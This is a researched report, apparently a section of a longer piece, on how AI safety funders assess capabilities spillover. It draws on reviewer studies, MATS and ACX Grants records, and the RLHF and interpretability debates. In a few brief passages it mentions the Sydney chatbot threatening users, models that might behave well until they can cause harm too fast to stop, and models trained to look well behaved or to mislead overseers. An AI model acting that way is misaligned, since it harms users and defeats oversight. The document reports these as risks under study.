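Reviewers also have trouble judging proposals near the funding cutoff. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* describes an analysis of 130,000 grants from the US National Institutes of Health, in which grants with better review scores led to more citations and patents. A reanalysis found that this held only for the top 2% of scores. Between the top 2% and the top 20%, scores predicted almost nothing about how a grant would turn out. The Long-Term Future Fund accepted about 19% of applications in its last published period, and many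 of its hardest choices may therefore have been in a similar range.

Reviewers can agree and still be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that accepted papers by counting their references would agree perfectly and still choose badly. Reviewers would also agree if they all underestimated what capabilities teams would do with a method.

### Predicting who will use it

Few researchers have asked reviewers to predict whether other people will take up a piece of research. The 2014 NeurIPS reviewers answered a similar question when they marked each paper as likely or unlikely to have a major impact. Two committees reviewed some of the same papers, and their answers had a correlation of 0.27, compared with 0.55 for their quality scores. Seven years later, Cortes and Lawrence looked up how often other researchers had cited the accepted papers. The impact marks had a correlation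 of 0.16 with citations, and the quality scores had essentially none.

The yes-or-no format and the absence of rejected papers probably lowered these correlations. Citations are also a poor guide to what companies do, since a company can use a method without citing it. Still, these reviewers were experts reading finished papers, and a fund manager reading a four-page proposal has less information than they did.

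Of the processes these studies examine, the NeurIPS 2021 ethics review is the closest to a screen for harmful research. The review form asked every reviewer whether the paper needed a separate ethics review. Of the 882 papers that went to two committees, one committee flagged 23 and the other flagged 22, but Beygelzimer and colleagues found that only three papers were on both lists. Random flagging would have produced an overlap of less than one, so the reviewers shared some basis for flagging papers, but either committee alone would have missed most of the papers the other flagged.

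The form required reviewers to answer a question about ethics, but the organisers thought reviewers had difficulty because they were unsure which papers to flag. The form listed concerns such as discrimination, privacy and harmful applications, but not faster AI progress. A small fund that added a box marked "capabilities risk" would probably get similarly inconsistent answers unless it explained what counts. It could ask, for example, whether the method would make a model cheaper to train or better at tasks unrelated to the project.

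Engineers who build commercial models are best placed to judge capabilities spillover. They know which problems their teams are stuck on, but they may not be free to disclose them. They could also have a financial reason to call a useful method harmless. A member of the same company's safety team is easier to approach, but may know much less about what the training team needs.

### What the MATS grades can tell us

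Fellowships have some data on how well reviewers judge plans and people. An analysis dated 10 May 2026 compared the grades MATS fellows received for their research plans with their mentors' evaluations and their later publications. The analysis has no named author, but someone working for or with MATS almost certainly produced it, since it uses MATS's application records, mentor evaluations and alumni survey and includes advice on selecting the next cohort.

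The analysis uses rank correlation, as Ren and colleagues did for benchmarks, but on a scale from −1 to 1. Suppose graders rank five fellows from first to fifth, and the mentors put those same fellows third, fourth, first, second and fifth. The differences in rank are 2, 2, 2, 2 and 0. The calculation squares them, adds them up to get 16, and compares the total with the size of the group:

1 − (6 × 16) ÷ (5 × (5² − 1)) = 0.2

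So a correlation of 0.2 allows a lot of reshuffling. The graders' favourite came third, and the fellow they ranked third came first.

| Cohort | Correlation with mentors' evaluations | Correlation with having published | Correlation with number of publications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7th | 0.23 (72 fellows) | 0.08 (76 fellows) | 0.03 |
| 8th | 0.11 (98 fellows) | −0.03 (100 fellows) | −0.04 |
| 9th | 0.06 (86 fellows) | 0.04 (87 fellows) | 0.04 |

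The grades seem to become less informative over time, but the samples are too small to be sure. The true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0 to 0.44 in the seventh cohort and from −0.15 to 0.27 in the ninth. The ninth cohort also used the newer grading scheme, which may measure something that mentors don't. The ninth cohort's publication figures mean little so far, because its fellows had only about six months to publish. According to MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*, 14% had published anything.

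Mentors' evaluations are also an imperfect standard. Mentors rate fellows separately on skill in their field, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that a single factor accounted for 60–69% of the variation in these ratings, depending on the cohort. It attributes this to a halo effect, in which a rater who is impressed by one quality rates the others more highly too. But the best fellows may really have been better at all four.

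The halo effect could be a serious problem when judging whether an applicant is careful. Reviewers may credit a brilliant applicant with good judgment about publication that nobody has seen them exercise. A reviewer could ask a former supervisor for a specific example, such as a time when the applicant held back a result or asked for advice before sharing one. MATS found that, of the types of reference, those from AI safety organisations best predicted whether mentors would want an applicant. These references were only modestly related to later evaluations, and nobody tested whether they predicted careful handling of results.

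Technical tests have limits too. In three MATS cohorts, a coding test helped predict who was admitted but had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings of fellows. Mentors rated only those admitted, which would weaken any correlation, but the test clearly influenced selection more than it predicted performance.

The analysis did not test anyone's judgment of spillover. Neither mentors' ratings nor publication counts measure that judgment, and publication counts could even rank fellows in the wrong order. A fellow who found a dangerous training shortcut and kept it private would have one fewer paper than a fellow who published it.

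### Insiders or professional grantmakers?

The Long-Term Future Fund relied mostly on part-time managers who did the kind of work they funded. Its outgoing head argued that full-time grantmakers can struggle to back promising ideas that others overlook or look down on, and may be slow to change direction because of their past commitments to the community. He accepted that dedicated staff are very useful for processing many small grants.

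A critique published in 2025 came close to the opposite conclusion. Its author looked up the backgrounds of grantmakers at five AI safety funders, including the Long-Term Future Fund, and found that almost none had made grants at a mainstream foundation. The author argued that these funders should publish written criteria, score proposals on each one, and explain any decision that departs from the scores. Like Zhang, the author thought grantmakers in this field get too little feedback to learn much from their own results. The critique was mainly about policy grants, and several of the funders had turned down the author's own policy organisation.

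Written criteria would probably make reviewers a little more consistent. Hesselberg and colleagues recommend them but expect only small improvements, because most disagreement comes from how a particular reviewer reads a particular application. Correcting for each reviewer's general strictness or generosity would have reduced disagreement by only about 1.5%. For spillover, the bigger benefit might be that managers would have to write an answer, which would show whether they had considered the risk. Several of the Long-Term Future Fund's published write-ups contain nothing about capabilities.

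An obvious objection is that outsiders can't judge technical work, however good their forms are. A grantmaker from an arts foundation couldn't tell whether the honesty project would succeed or whether an AI company would want the result. The studies of reviewers show that experts are often inconsistent and sometimes no better than chance. But these findings don't refute the objection, because the studies mostly compare experts with other experts, and even the less specialised reviewers generally knew something about research.

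A different problem with insiders is that there are so few of them. MATS calls its selection process a "chain of trust", which starts with the advisers who help it choose mentors. For the winter 2024-25 cohort, 12 advisers rated prospective mentors, mostly in their own fields, from 1 to 10. The typical candidate received four ratings. MATS generally accepted anyone who averaged 7 or more and took some candidates between 5 and 7 to broaden the range of research.

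MATS kept the advisers' names private so they could be honest. A commenter objected that this meant outsiders could not check the process, and MATS later named ten of the 12. The list includes Ethan Perez, who had supervised MATS fellows, and Adam Gleave, who had evaluated grants for the Long-Term Future Fund, a MATS donor. Advisers had to declare conflicts of interest, and MATS ignored any ratings they gave themselves.

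There is no sign that these people abused their positions. Six of the 12 advisers worked on interpretability, but MATS accepted only 7 of the 24 interpretability researchers who applied, compared with 11 of the 18 who worked on overseeing and controlling AI. Still, if the same few people advise a fellowship, supervise its fellows and evaluate grants, a project can pass several reviews without being assessed by anyone who thinks differently about its risks.

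The conflict of interest that matters most for spillover is a reviewer's stake in their own research, which a declaration of friendships and financial ties wouldn't reveal. An interpretability researcher who concludes that a certain kind of interpretability work speeds up AI may have to question years of their own work. A professional grantmaker from outside the field doesn't have this reason to avoid that conclusion, but needs an insider to explain the evidence.

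A fund could ask a specialist whether the method is likely to work, ask an engineer whether companies would use it, and have someone with no stake in the field compare the answers. The specialist and engineer should write their answers separately before they talk because, as Hesselberg and colleagues warn, reviewers who agree after a discussion may only be deferring to the most senior or confident person. This process would be excessive for a $5,000 reading group grant, but it might take only a few hours for a $100,000 project to develop a new training method.

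## How is informal advice from outside researchers used?

Few small funders can consult a specialist, an engineer and a disinterested outsider on every difficult proposal, so they mostly ask people they know. The best-documented example is the first round of ACX Grants, which Scott Alexander ran through his blog in late 2021. The round covered projects of all kinds, and he passed the AI proposals to the Long-Term Future Fund. But he described whom he asked, how much they agreed and what they missed, which AI safety funders rarely do.

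### One blogger and 656 applications

In Astral Codex Ten's *So You Want To Run A Microgrants Program*, Alexander recalled that he had about $1.5 million to give away and 656 applications to read, and that people had told him to reply within a month or two. He tried to compare $60,000 for computer simulations of possible antibiotics with $60,000 for a study of gender norms. His guesses at the chance that the simulations would find a new drug ranged from 10% to 0.00001%.

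Organisations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, put him in touch with experts on global poverty, animal welfare and the long-term future. They had no similar network for biology, so he improvised a panel of five: an ex-girlfriend who worked in biotech; two of her friends, one of whom turned out to be a semi-professional grantmaker; a Harvard graduate student who commented on his blog; and a woman he had once met at a party. The woman from the party could tell him which obscure immune cell would cause a side effect the applicants weren't expecting, or that a little-known laboratory in Kazakhstan had already studied the same problem.

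The panel members' ratings correlated at 0.55 with each other, but only 0.15 with Alexander's guesses. He took this as a sign that they were picking up something real. He was probably right, because if they had agreed only about the hopeless applications, he would have agreed with them too. But at least three of the five already knew one another, so they may have shared some blind spots.

On three proposals, one evaluator gave the highest possible rating and another gave the lowest. Some disagreements were about the science, but in others one evaluator was excited by what a proposal would let scientists do with viruses, and another pointed out that this included bioterrorism. A cheaper way to train AI models could split a panel similarly. Averaging the two ratings would make such a project look mediocre, even though neither evaluator thought it was. Alexander made all the final decisions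 himself, but he doesn't say what he decided about these three proposals.

The biologists also recommended one project because its science was sound, but they missed possible signs of trouble in its funding and staffing. Misha Gurevich, a friend of Alexander's who invested his own money in start-ups, asked why the team needed a grant when an incubator known for funding its teams well had backed it a few years earlier. An impressive executive had also disappeared from the team's reports since then. Gurevich suspected that the incubator had lost faith in the team. Alexander had not known that investors routinely check for this, and he asked Gurevich to join the evaluators.

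A panel member also helped Alexander interpret endorsements. Several applicants said that George Church, a famous Harvard biologist, was advising them. Alexander was impressed until the panel member, who had worked for Church, explained that Church had a huge number of students and found it hard to say no.

In Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results*, Alexander told unsuccessful applicants that reviewers had sometimes worried about who might use their work. His half-joking list of possible users included terrorists, dictators, "AI capabilities researchers" and Republicans. Small funders rarely cite capabilities spillover publicly as a reason for rejection, and he didn't say how many projects it affected. Since the AI proposals had gone to the Long-Term Future Fund, the worry may have been about research in another field, such as neuroscience. He turned down other projects because he couldn't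 find anyone qualified to evaluate them.

### What the later rounds add

By 2025, Alexander had a more organised way to find advisers. Astral Codex Ten's *Apply for an ACX Grant 2025* (2025) invited experts to volunteer through a form and offered each one or two proposals in their own field. About 100 volunteers received no proposals because none clearly matched their expertise. Alexander still rejected some of the 654 applications because his team couldn't evaluate them deeply enough, according to Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025).

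This time the team had its own AI evaluators: Oliver Habryka, Sydney von Arx and Jake Mendel. The outside consultants included the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda and Alex Turner, whose work on steering models the Long-Term Future Fund had supported. The credits don't list what either of them advised on. One of the 42 grants was $25,000 to improve language models' forecasts. Prediction is a general capability, so an adviser might well have mentioned spillover, but the announcement describes only the method and what the money would pay for.

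Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates*, a follow-up on the earlier rounds, shows how little an adviser can foresee. In 2021, the statistician Michael Sklar received $100,000 to develop software for checking drug trial designs. After GPT-4 came out, his team switched to AI safety, and he and a colleague later worked at Anthropic on a study of how its models work internally. An expert on drug trials would have had no reason to consider how the grant might affect AI.

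Alexander also concluded that he should have trusted his own doubts when he liked an idea but couldn't see how it would lead to anything beyond an interesting first result, because those doubts were almost always right. He was judging in hindsight and may have remembered mainly the doubts that came true. Still, these doubts were about the theory of change, which a specialist who likes the method may not examine closely.

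### Four ways to ask

Other funders and programmes get outside advice through at least four informal channels, which differ in what is recorded and whether the applicant can respond.

| Channel | What outsiders can usually see | Can the applicant reply? |
|---|---|---|
| Private message to a specialist | Nothing, or an anonymised summary | Only if the funder passes on the objection |
| Reference | At most, that the funder asked for one | Rarely |
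| Comments on a shared draft | The revised plan | Yes, before the decision |
| Question to another funder | Nothing | Rarely, and the applicant may not know about it |

Linch Zhang's anonymised cases from the Long-Term Future Fund show how private advice from outside researchers can reveal weaknesses in an application. In one case, an academic had proposed research on existential safety in a subject none of the fund's managers knew. Zhang asked around until he found a respected scientist in a neighbouring field, who told him that the supposedly new approach was common. In another case, the adviser didn't know the applicant's subfield but thought the published work lacked rigour by the standards of the wider field.

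The second adviser could easily have been wrong, and the applicant might have been able to explain why. But the fund usually didn't give rejected applicants reasons in this much detail. Zhang once wrote fairly elaborate feedback for an applicant, then accepted advice not to send it. In *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker* (2022), he argued that detailed feedback rarely improves a rejected project enough to justify the grantmaker's time. ACX Grants partly addresses this problem by allowing evaluators to email or call applicants with questions before deciding.

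References have a different weakness when the applicant chooses the referee, who may know the applicant well but never have considered spillover.

Comments on a shared draft are the fairest way to give informal advice because the applicant can answer an objection or change the plan. AI Safety Camp's template also has a section where applicants name the people who contributed to their proposal. If applicants fill in this section fully, readers of the public plan can see who influenced it, but not who objected to what.

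Asking other funders about an applicant can reveal problems that a proposal wouldn't mention. In one of Zhang's cases, another grantmaker had rejected the applicant and warned Zhang of serious doubts about the project leader's competence, in a field where mistakes could be dangerous. But in 2023, Austin Chen of Manifund estimated that the platform had checked with other funders on only two of its roughly 20 grants, mostly because it didn't want to bother them. He thought such checks were worthwhile for grants above about $50,000. They are easier in a funding round, when a funder can send one list of 40 names instead of 40 separate requests.

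A newer platform, grantmaking.ai, has tried to make more of this advice public. *We're building grantmaking.ai* (2026) argues that experienced grantmakers share their real opinions in private, where new donors can't see them. The platform originally promised to publish every review in its first grant round. By the time of *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* (2026), it was also offering donors access to private comments from reviewers and other funders. Applicants can respond to public comments, but a private comment may influence several donors without the applicant seeing it.

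The platform set aside $100,000 of its $1 million for the best commenters to give away, which may persuade more people to read proposals carefully. The organisers hadn't decided how to handle negative comments when they announced the platform, and they admitted that low-quality reviews could help harmful projects get funded.

### When funders copy one another

In an information cascade, people follow earlier decisions instead of making their own assessments, so one early opinion can count many times. Alexander worried about starting one. If two grantmakers have approved a project and he funds it partly for that reason, the applicant can tell the next donor that three grantmakers approve. Some applicants asked him for any amount he could spare, just so they could tell a much richer donor that he supported them.

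Approval from several funders can be much stronger evidence when they judge independently than when they copy each other. Suppose each funder approves 70% of good projects and 30% of harmful ones. Three funders who judge independently will all approve 34% of good projects and about 3% of harmful ones, so three approvals are nearly 13 times as likely for a good project as for a harmful one. If two of the funders copy the first, all three will approve 70% of good projects and 30% of harmful ones. Three approvals are then only 2.3 times as likely for a good project, which is no better evidence than one funder's approval. A fourth donor who sees three names on a web page can't tell whether those funders judged independently.

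One funder's rejection can also lead to another's. Some of Alexander's reviewers recommended rejecting some projects that otherwise looked excellent. They reasoned that a clever applicant must also have applied to a better-suited funder, and that if that funder had said no, the project was probably bad. Alexander didn't know whether they were right, but their reasoning prevented a grant in a few marginal cases. If the other funder had reasoned the same way about him, both could have rejected a project that neither had found anything wrong with.

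Collecting opinions separately is one defence here too. A commenter suggested this to grantmaking.ai, and the organisers replied that they had considered hiding reviewers' scores from each other but decided against it for that round. An even simpler defence is to ask an earlier funder whether anyone there examined the risk of spillover.

### When one optimist is enough

Funders who never consult each other face the opposite problem, which *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls the unilateralist's curse. When several well-meaning people can each act alone, a harmful action will happen as soon as one of them wrongly concludes that it is beneficial. One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, who released a few European rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many others could have done so but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied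 and destroyed large areas of farmland.

If each person has a probability p of making this mistake, and there are N people, the chance that at least one of them makes it is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose three funders independently consider a harmful project, and each has a 70% chance of spotting the problem. The chance that all three spot it is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, so the project has a 66% chance of getting past at least one of them. With five funders, that chance rises to 83%. Nobody has to be careless or selfish for this to happen, and each new funder makes it more likely.

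The result depends on who has to agree. The table also assumes that each funder recognises a good project 70% of the time.

| Who decides | Harmful project gets funded | Good project gets funded |
|---|---|---|
| One funder | 30% | 70% |
| Any one of three | 66% | 97% |
| A majority of three | 22% | 78% |
| All three must agree | 3% | 34% |

Requiring everyone to agree stops nearly all harmful projects, but also about two-thirds of the good ones. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the unilateralist's curse in reverse, because the most pessimistic person decides for everyone. A majority vote does better than a single funder on both kinds of project. But small funders don't vote together. Even in the S-process, where they consider the same projects, one funder can fund a project that another's adviser opposes.

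In the ACX round, another donor offered to fund any AI proposals that the Long-Term Future Fund didn't want. If the fund had rejected a project because of spillover, this donor could have funded it anyway without knowing the reason. Alexander doesn't say whether he accepted the offer.

A funder can allow for the curse without talking to anyone. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people imagine they are the most optimistic member of the group and ask whether they would still go ahead. In one of their models, a person deciding alone should act whenever the estimated benefit is above zero. With two people, each should wait for an estimate of at least 0.54, and with four, at least 1, which is the typical size of one person's error. *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* (2026) similarly warns new grantmakers that if nobody else will fund a project, there may be a good reason.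 This is the adverse selection problem Zhang described.

One objection is that people who go against the majority are sometimes right. Chen recalled that two other funders had turned down his prediction market, Manifold, before ACX Grants gave it $20,000. It became one of the programme's biggest successes, and its founders later created Manifund. A majority vote might have stopped both. Bostrom and colleagues accept that acting alone may historically have done more good than harm, perhaps because people were otherwise too deferential. They argue that the curse still exists, and that scientists today have less deference to overcome.

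For a small funder, the reason for the earlier rejections matters more than their number. An optimistic funder can reasonably overrule doubts about a project's quality, but should be slower to overrule doubts about spillover, because nobody can withdraw a training method once it is public.

### What sharing opinions fixes, and what it worsens

After Zhang explained why his fund rarely published its reasons for rejection, Alexander asked why grantmakers didn't have a private channel for asking each other about applicants. Zhang replied that his fund was working on something similar with several others. A colleague added that the fund had been exchanging information fairly regularly with one team at Open Philanthropy for about a year, but that data protection made this difficult for most applications.

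A commenter called Yellow objected that the usual reasons for not publishing criticism also apply to sharing it privately. If a judgment is too subjective or unkind to publish, it may also be unfair to pass it around a small group of funders when the applicant can't respond. One adviser's hasty opinion could then influence several funds' decisions about the same person. Another commenter was uncomfortable with funders sharing anything they wouldn't also tell the applicant. Chen suggested a channel where only grantmakers could post but anyone could read.

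Zhang thought funders should tell each other about serious problems with an applicant's character, private work that others can't inspect, and expert opinions in fields the other funder doesn't know. He thought they should not share the mere fact that a proposal fell below their own threshold, or anything an applicant told them in confidence. He didn't mention spillover, but his rule about expert opinions seems to cover an engineer's view that companies would quickly adopt a method. It doesn't seem to cover a fund manager's vague unease about the same method, and sharing that unease might start a cascade.

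Funders could also ask applicants to say who had rejected the project and why. Zhang liked the idea of a standard question about earlier rejections, though he thought it would be hard to decide which funders to include. Grantees of grantmaking.ai must report any other funding they receive during the round, according to Manifund's *grantmaking.ai* page. The page doesn't mention a duty to report rejections, so the platform may learn about a project's other funders without learning who turned it down.

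Sharing a proposal for advice is hardest when the information in it is dangerous. A funder who sends a promising training method to five engineers to ask whether it would help AI companies also spreads knowledge of the method. Bostrom and colleagues recognise this limit, noting that people may disagree about whether to disclose the information.

The person best able to assess a project may also be a competitor. By the 2025 follow-up, the only evaluator Alexander trusted to understand one grantee's work on making egg cells had started a rival company, so Alexander could only hope that the reported progress was good. In AI safety, a rival could exaggerate a project's risk of spillover to keep money for a different approach, or play down the risk because their own work has the same problem. Neither seems to have been publicly documented, but private advice would leave little evidence of it.

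The people with the most conflicts of interest often know the most, so excluding everyone with a connection isn't a good solution. Zhang at first withdrew from decisions over even small conflicts, but later settled on a looser rule. He would always withdraw over a romantic relationship, very probably over a shared employer or home, and probably over a close friendship. He would usually just disclose anything weaker. In the 2025 ACX round, two evaluators received $50,000 each for their own projects, and Alexander brought in an outside funder to help cover those grants.

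A funder can sometimes avoid both leaks and rivalry by asking narrower questions. An engineer at an AI company can say whether a 10% cut in the cost of a particular training step would matter to their team without seeing the proposal. The funder could show the full method to one specialist who works elsewhere and ask only whether a saving of that size is plausible.

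## Which judgments were disputed or later revised?

A funder's adviser can wrongly predict that AI companies won't want a method. Oliver Habryka, one of the Long-Term Future Fund's managers, thinks some safety researchers made this mistake about RLHF. He recalls arguing for about two years that RLHF removed an obstacle to selling AI products, which its supporters doubted.

OpenAI's own staff developed RLHF, so no small funder had to decide whether it should go ahead. The argument about RLHF concerns a research direction, as does most of the argument about interpretability. Public disputes over particular grants are harder to find, and the two best documented involve a large funder.

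### How RLHF works

RLHF turns people's preferences into a training signal in three steps:

1. People see two of a model's answers to the same request and choose the better one.
2. Developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those choices. It gives every answer a score.
3. The original model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the developers adjust the original model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

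In the usual version of the second step, the gap between two scores gives the chance that a person will prefer one answer to the other:

Chance of preferring A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the reward model predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. If the gap is 3 points, it predicts 95%.

The reward model learns only which answers people choose. People may prefer an answer because it is honest, or because it is clear, confident or useful at work, and training strengthens whichever qualities they favour. A model trained only to predict internet text may treat a request as the start of a document and continue it. RLHF can make the model easier to sell by training it to do what the request asks and to avoid answers that would embarrass the company.

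Paul Christiano began writing about this approach in 2015 and worked on it at OpenAI from 2017. He thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was for people, perhaps with help from AI systems, to judge a model's actions and train it towards the ones they approved of. He expected the basic version to have problems, because consequences are hard to judge and a system might behave well until it could do harm too quickly for anyone to stop it. He wanted to study possible fixes, such as debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge. But the fixes also depended on learning from expensive human judgments, which most researchers he talked to considered impractical.

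The first experiments in 2017 went better than Christiano expected. An early attempt with language models that year did not, and OpenAI finished its first RLHF project on language models only in 2019. Christiano's team then improved the method until it seemed ready for products, and some team members began applying it to them. ChatGPT followed in November 2022. Analysts at UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users in January 2023.

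### Christiano's defence and its critics

In early 2023, Christiano published a defence of work on RLHF, arguing that it had made little difference to AI companies' income so far because training a model to imitate good answers written by people worked nearly as well. Habryka said he was very confused by this argument so soon after the release of ChatGPT, which he thought differed from GPT-3 mainly in its use of RLHF. He guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities research as $10 billion of extra investment, mostly because of RLHF.

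Christiano replied that the underlying model had also improved a lot since GPT-3. Anyone could now talk to it on a web page, and most people hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He mentioned comparisons between an OpenAI model trained on examples of good answers and another trained with RLHF, in which RLHF brought a real but modest gain.

A few weeks later, Microsoft released a Bing chatbot, Sydney, that insulted and threatened some of its users. Habryka saw this as new evidence. An outside researcher had guessed that Microsoft trained Sydney without RLHF, and if so, the next-best method had produced something Microsoft couldn't sell. Another participant thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly, because Sydney repeated itself more than older models that also lacked RLHF. Sydney could also search the web, which gave hostile users another way to manipulate it. Sydney differed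 in too many ways to settle the question, but it did expose a weakness in Christiano's comparisons. A small gain in average quality may hide a large gain in how well a chatbot resists attempts to break it.

Christiano also argued that someone else would have developed RLHF. He believed that John Schulman's team at OpenAI had built ChatGPT, and that Schulman would have used this method or something equally good. Habryka was unimpressed, because Schulman was also motivated by safety and might have listened to a forceful argument against the work. In the year and a half that Habryka counted between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, no other capabilities lab had set up its own RLHF system, apart from Anthropic, which largely consisted of former OpenAI staff. (The gap was actually almost two and a half years, which helps his case.)

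Habryka added that this had not been the main disagreement before ChatGPT. At that time, supporters told him that the work might well not happen without them, and they answered his worry by denying that RLHF removed a commercial obstacle. He recalled Christiano reasoning that if it did, more capabilities researchers would already have been working on it, though he said he might be misremembering the details. If safety researchers developed RLHF two years sooner than others would have, both the safety research that depended on it and the better chatbots came sooner too.

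Christiano answered that the timing favoured safety. His team did the work before it mattered much commercially, so researchers could start on the next problems early while companies gained little. This position is coherent, but it is weakened by his admission that he had expected follow-up research, such as debate, to start producing interesting results with fairly small models. The models had to be about 100 times larger than he thought. Researchers could therefore have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent those years on something else, which he called the most compelling argument against the work's impact.

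Christiano thought delay itself might not have helped. If AI systems had stayed awkward to use, people would have underestimated them for longer, and progress might have been more sudden once people caught on. He also expected most useful safety research to happen when models were close to being dangerous, because researchers could then study deception and similar problems directly. He thought these effects would cancel most of the benefit of going slower. Habryka worried more about competition than about timing. ChatGPT had started a race between Microsoft and Google, and he considered both less careful than the smaller labs that had been leading until then.

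Some critics also said that RLHF hides problems by training models to look well behaved. Christiano replied that researchers could still train models without it, and that RLHF makes it easier to create realistic examples of a model misleading its overseers. He took more seriously the claim that the whole approach can't work for very advanced AI. He conceded that most of the benefits wouldn't be real if that were true, but he didn't think anyone had shown it.

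Once the two men put numbers on their disagreement, it became smaller.

| | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Extra AI investment because of ChatGPT | Probably happy to accept 2–5% of the total | $10 billion, out of $200–500 billion |
| How much sooner ChatGPT's release brought powerful AI | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks |
| RLHF's part in ChatGPT's effect | Small, since imitation would have done much the same | At least half |

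Christiano first called the $10 billion figure totally unreasonable, but he was thinking of a much narrower kind of investment. Habryka accepted a correction to his arithmetic, then raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by 50% when he saw the user figures. Neither changed his mind about RLHF. Christiano later made a wild guess that all his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI had brought powerful AI closer by a few days. He thought the stronger criticism of people like him was that they had helped train language models at all.

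Later in 2023, two managers of the Long-Term Future Fund sided at least partly with the critics while answering a prospective donor's questions about spillover. One named RLHF as probably the strongest candidate for harmful spillover from technical safety research, and was a little worried about Constitutional AI for similar reasons. The other believed that people in the AI safety community who had advanced capabilities had nearly always done so intentionally. The only exceptions this manager could think of were a few people who started doing applied RLHF research. The manager thought it was not good to have helped make language models commercially viable, but found it unclear how much difference those people had made. Neither manager offered new evidence, and both were giving informed opinions about the same facts that Christiano and Habryka had argued over.

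A fund manager can assess an RLHF proposal without settling the historical argument. Even Christiano rejects the idea that progress on RLHF is automatically progress on safety, and he wants each project to show which important failure it addresses. His examples include getting correct answers in areas where human judges can't easily check them, and finding cases where a model seems to have information that it leaves out of its answers. A plan to collect more ratings of ordinary chatbot answers would be hard to justify by that standard, and companies already have strong incentives to do that work.

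### Should interpretability researchers publish?

A dispute about interpretability began in earnest in 2023. *The risk reward tradeoff of interpretability research*, a critical essay from that year, explains that the field appeals to so many people because models that nobody understands are harder to use, harder to improve and riskier to rely on. Safety researchers care mainly about the risk, but a company would pay to solve all three problems.

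Soares (2023), in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, wanted the field to grow, which was unusual for a critic. He guessed that it was not yet close to any insight that would significantly improve capabilities. But he expected researchers to stumble on serious capability improvements before they learned enough about models to make a real difference to safety, and he thought they would have to start working in private before they found those improvements. He suggested a network of researchers from different organisations who would share results freely with each other and promise not to use them to advance capabilities.

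One reply to Soares compared interpretability to cars and programming libraries, which became good because thousands of people used them, complained about them and fixed small faults. If the field mainly produces tools, secrecy would make them worse. This commenter would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner if everyone could then look inside their models and did. Another commenter argued that if only worried researchers keep quiet, those who aren't worried will progress fastest because they share their work. Soares's argument for secrecy is strongest if the important results are a few big insights that would fit on a page.

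Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan took up the same question in April 2023 and looked for actual cases. They described three routes from interpretability to capabilities:

- An attempt to make a model easier to understand could directly make it more capable.
- A finding could give someone else the idea for a better design.
- Interpretability tools could help engineers find faults and test changes faster.

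They knew of no example of the direct route. For the second route, they found two papers whose authors confirmed that interpretability research had been a core motivation. They suspected that they had found so few examples because interpretability was not yet advanced enough to be much use for anything. Better tools would probably help both safety and capabilities.

They recommended showing risky results to a few trusted people first, and asked several researchers for their opinions. One would publish almost everything. Another thought that proper understanding would mean being able to write a program as good as GPT-2 by hand, without any training, and that anyone who could do this could probably improve models enormously. Nate Soares repeated his wish for a closed network. Stephen Casper argued that if work is too risky to publish, people often shouldn't do it at all. Neel Nanda similarly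 cared more about which projects people choose than about what they publish, but he thought it was too hard and too paralysing to worry about every indirect way that a basic finding could help capabilities.

Casper's and Nanda's answers matter most to funders, because a grantmaker can decide not to fund a project but usually has little control over publication once the money is paid. Nanda also thought newcomers without a mentor worried far too much, since a first project is unlikely to produce good research, let alone an accidental breakthrough. If he is right, a small fund can spend most of its screening time on experienced applicants, even though it is most inclined to trust them.

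### When someone used the findings

Both papers that Hobbhahn and Chan found drew on Anthropic's research into induction heads, which are parts of a language model that detect repeated patterns. If "Mr" came before "Dursley" earlier in a text, an induction head helps the model predict "Dursley" the next time it reads "Mr". Anthropic's researchers wanted to understand how models learn from the text in their input.

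*Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a forum post, follows what happened next. In December 2022, another group published H3, a language model design that replaces most of the usual mechanism, called attention, with a cheaper one called a state space model. Attention compares every word with every other word, so its cost rises with the square of the text's length. The cost of the state space design rises with the length multiplied by its logarithm. For a text that grows from 1,000 words to 10,000, the difference is large:

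- Attention: 10² = 100 times the cost
- State space model: 10 × (4 ÷ 3) = about 13 times the cost

H3's designers studied a simple memory task that attention handles well and sketched a small attention model that could solve it. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* records that they credited the induction heads paper for the idea. The Hyena team, which built a successor to H3, went further and wrote that its work "would not have been possible" without several sources of help, including research on how these models work internally.

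This is good evidence that the designers used the findings, since they had no obvious reason to exaggerate how much they relied on safety research. It is weaker evidence of harm. The post's author thought the two papers would probably not shorten the time to powerful AI by much. Chan commented on the post that he knew of other papers that credited interpretability for an improvement, but of none that had contributed to the best models. He noted that most clever changes to a model's structure stop helping once developers train larger models with more data.

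Chan's verdict may need updating. Mamba, a state space design from December 2023, built on H3, and IBM and other companies have since put Mamba layers into commercial language models. The induction heads paper probably deserves little credit for this, because researchers were already developing state space models and had an obvious commercial reason to reduce the computation needed for long texts. The case does show that a funder might have to wait a long time to learn whether a project contributed to capabilities.

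*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an undated defence of the field by a Stanford researcher, makes an older and broader claim. It credits the study of attention with many basic improvements to models. The researcher counts these improvements as successes, though someone screening for spillover would see them as a warning.

Chan warned against taking much comfort from the clean record, because a single important advance could outweigh everything before it. If one interpretability finding in 200 leads to a major capability gain, the chance that 50 findings in a row are all harmless is 0.995^50, or about 78%. A fund that had supported 50 such projects without incident would therefore have learned very little about the risk of the next one.

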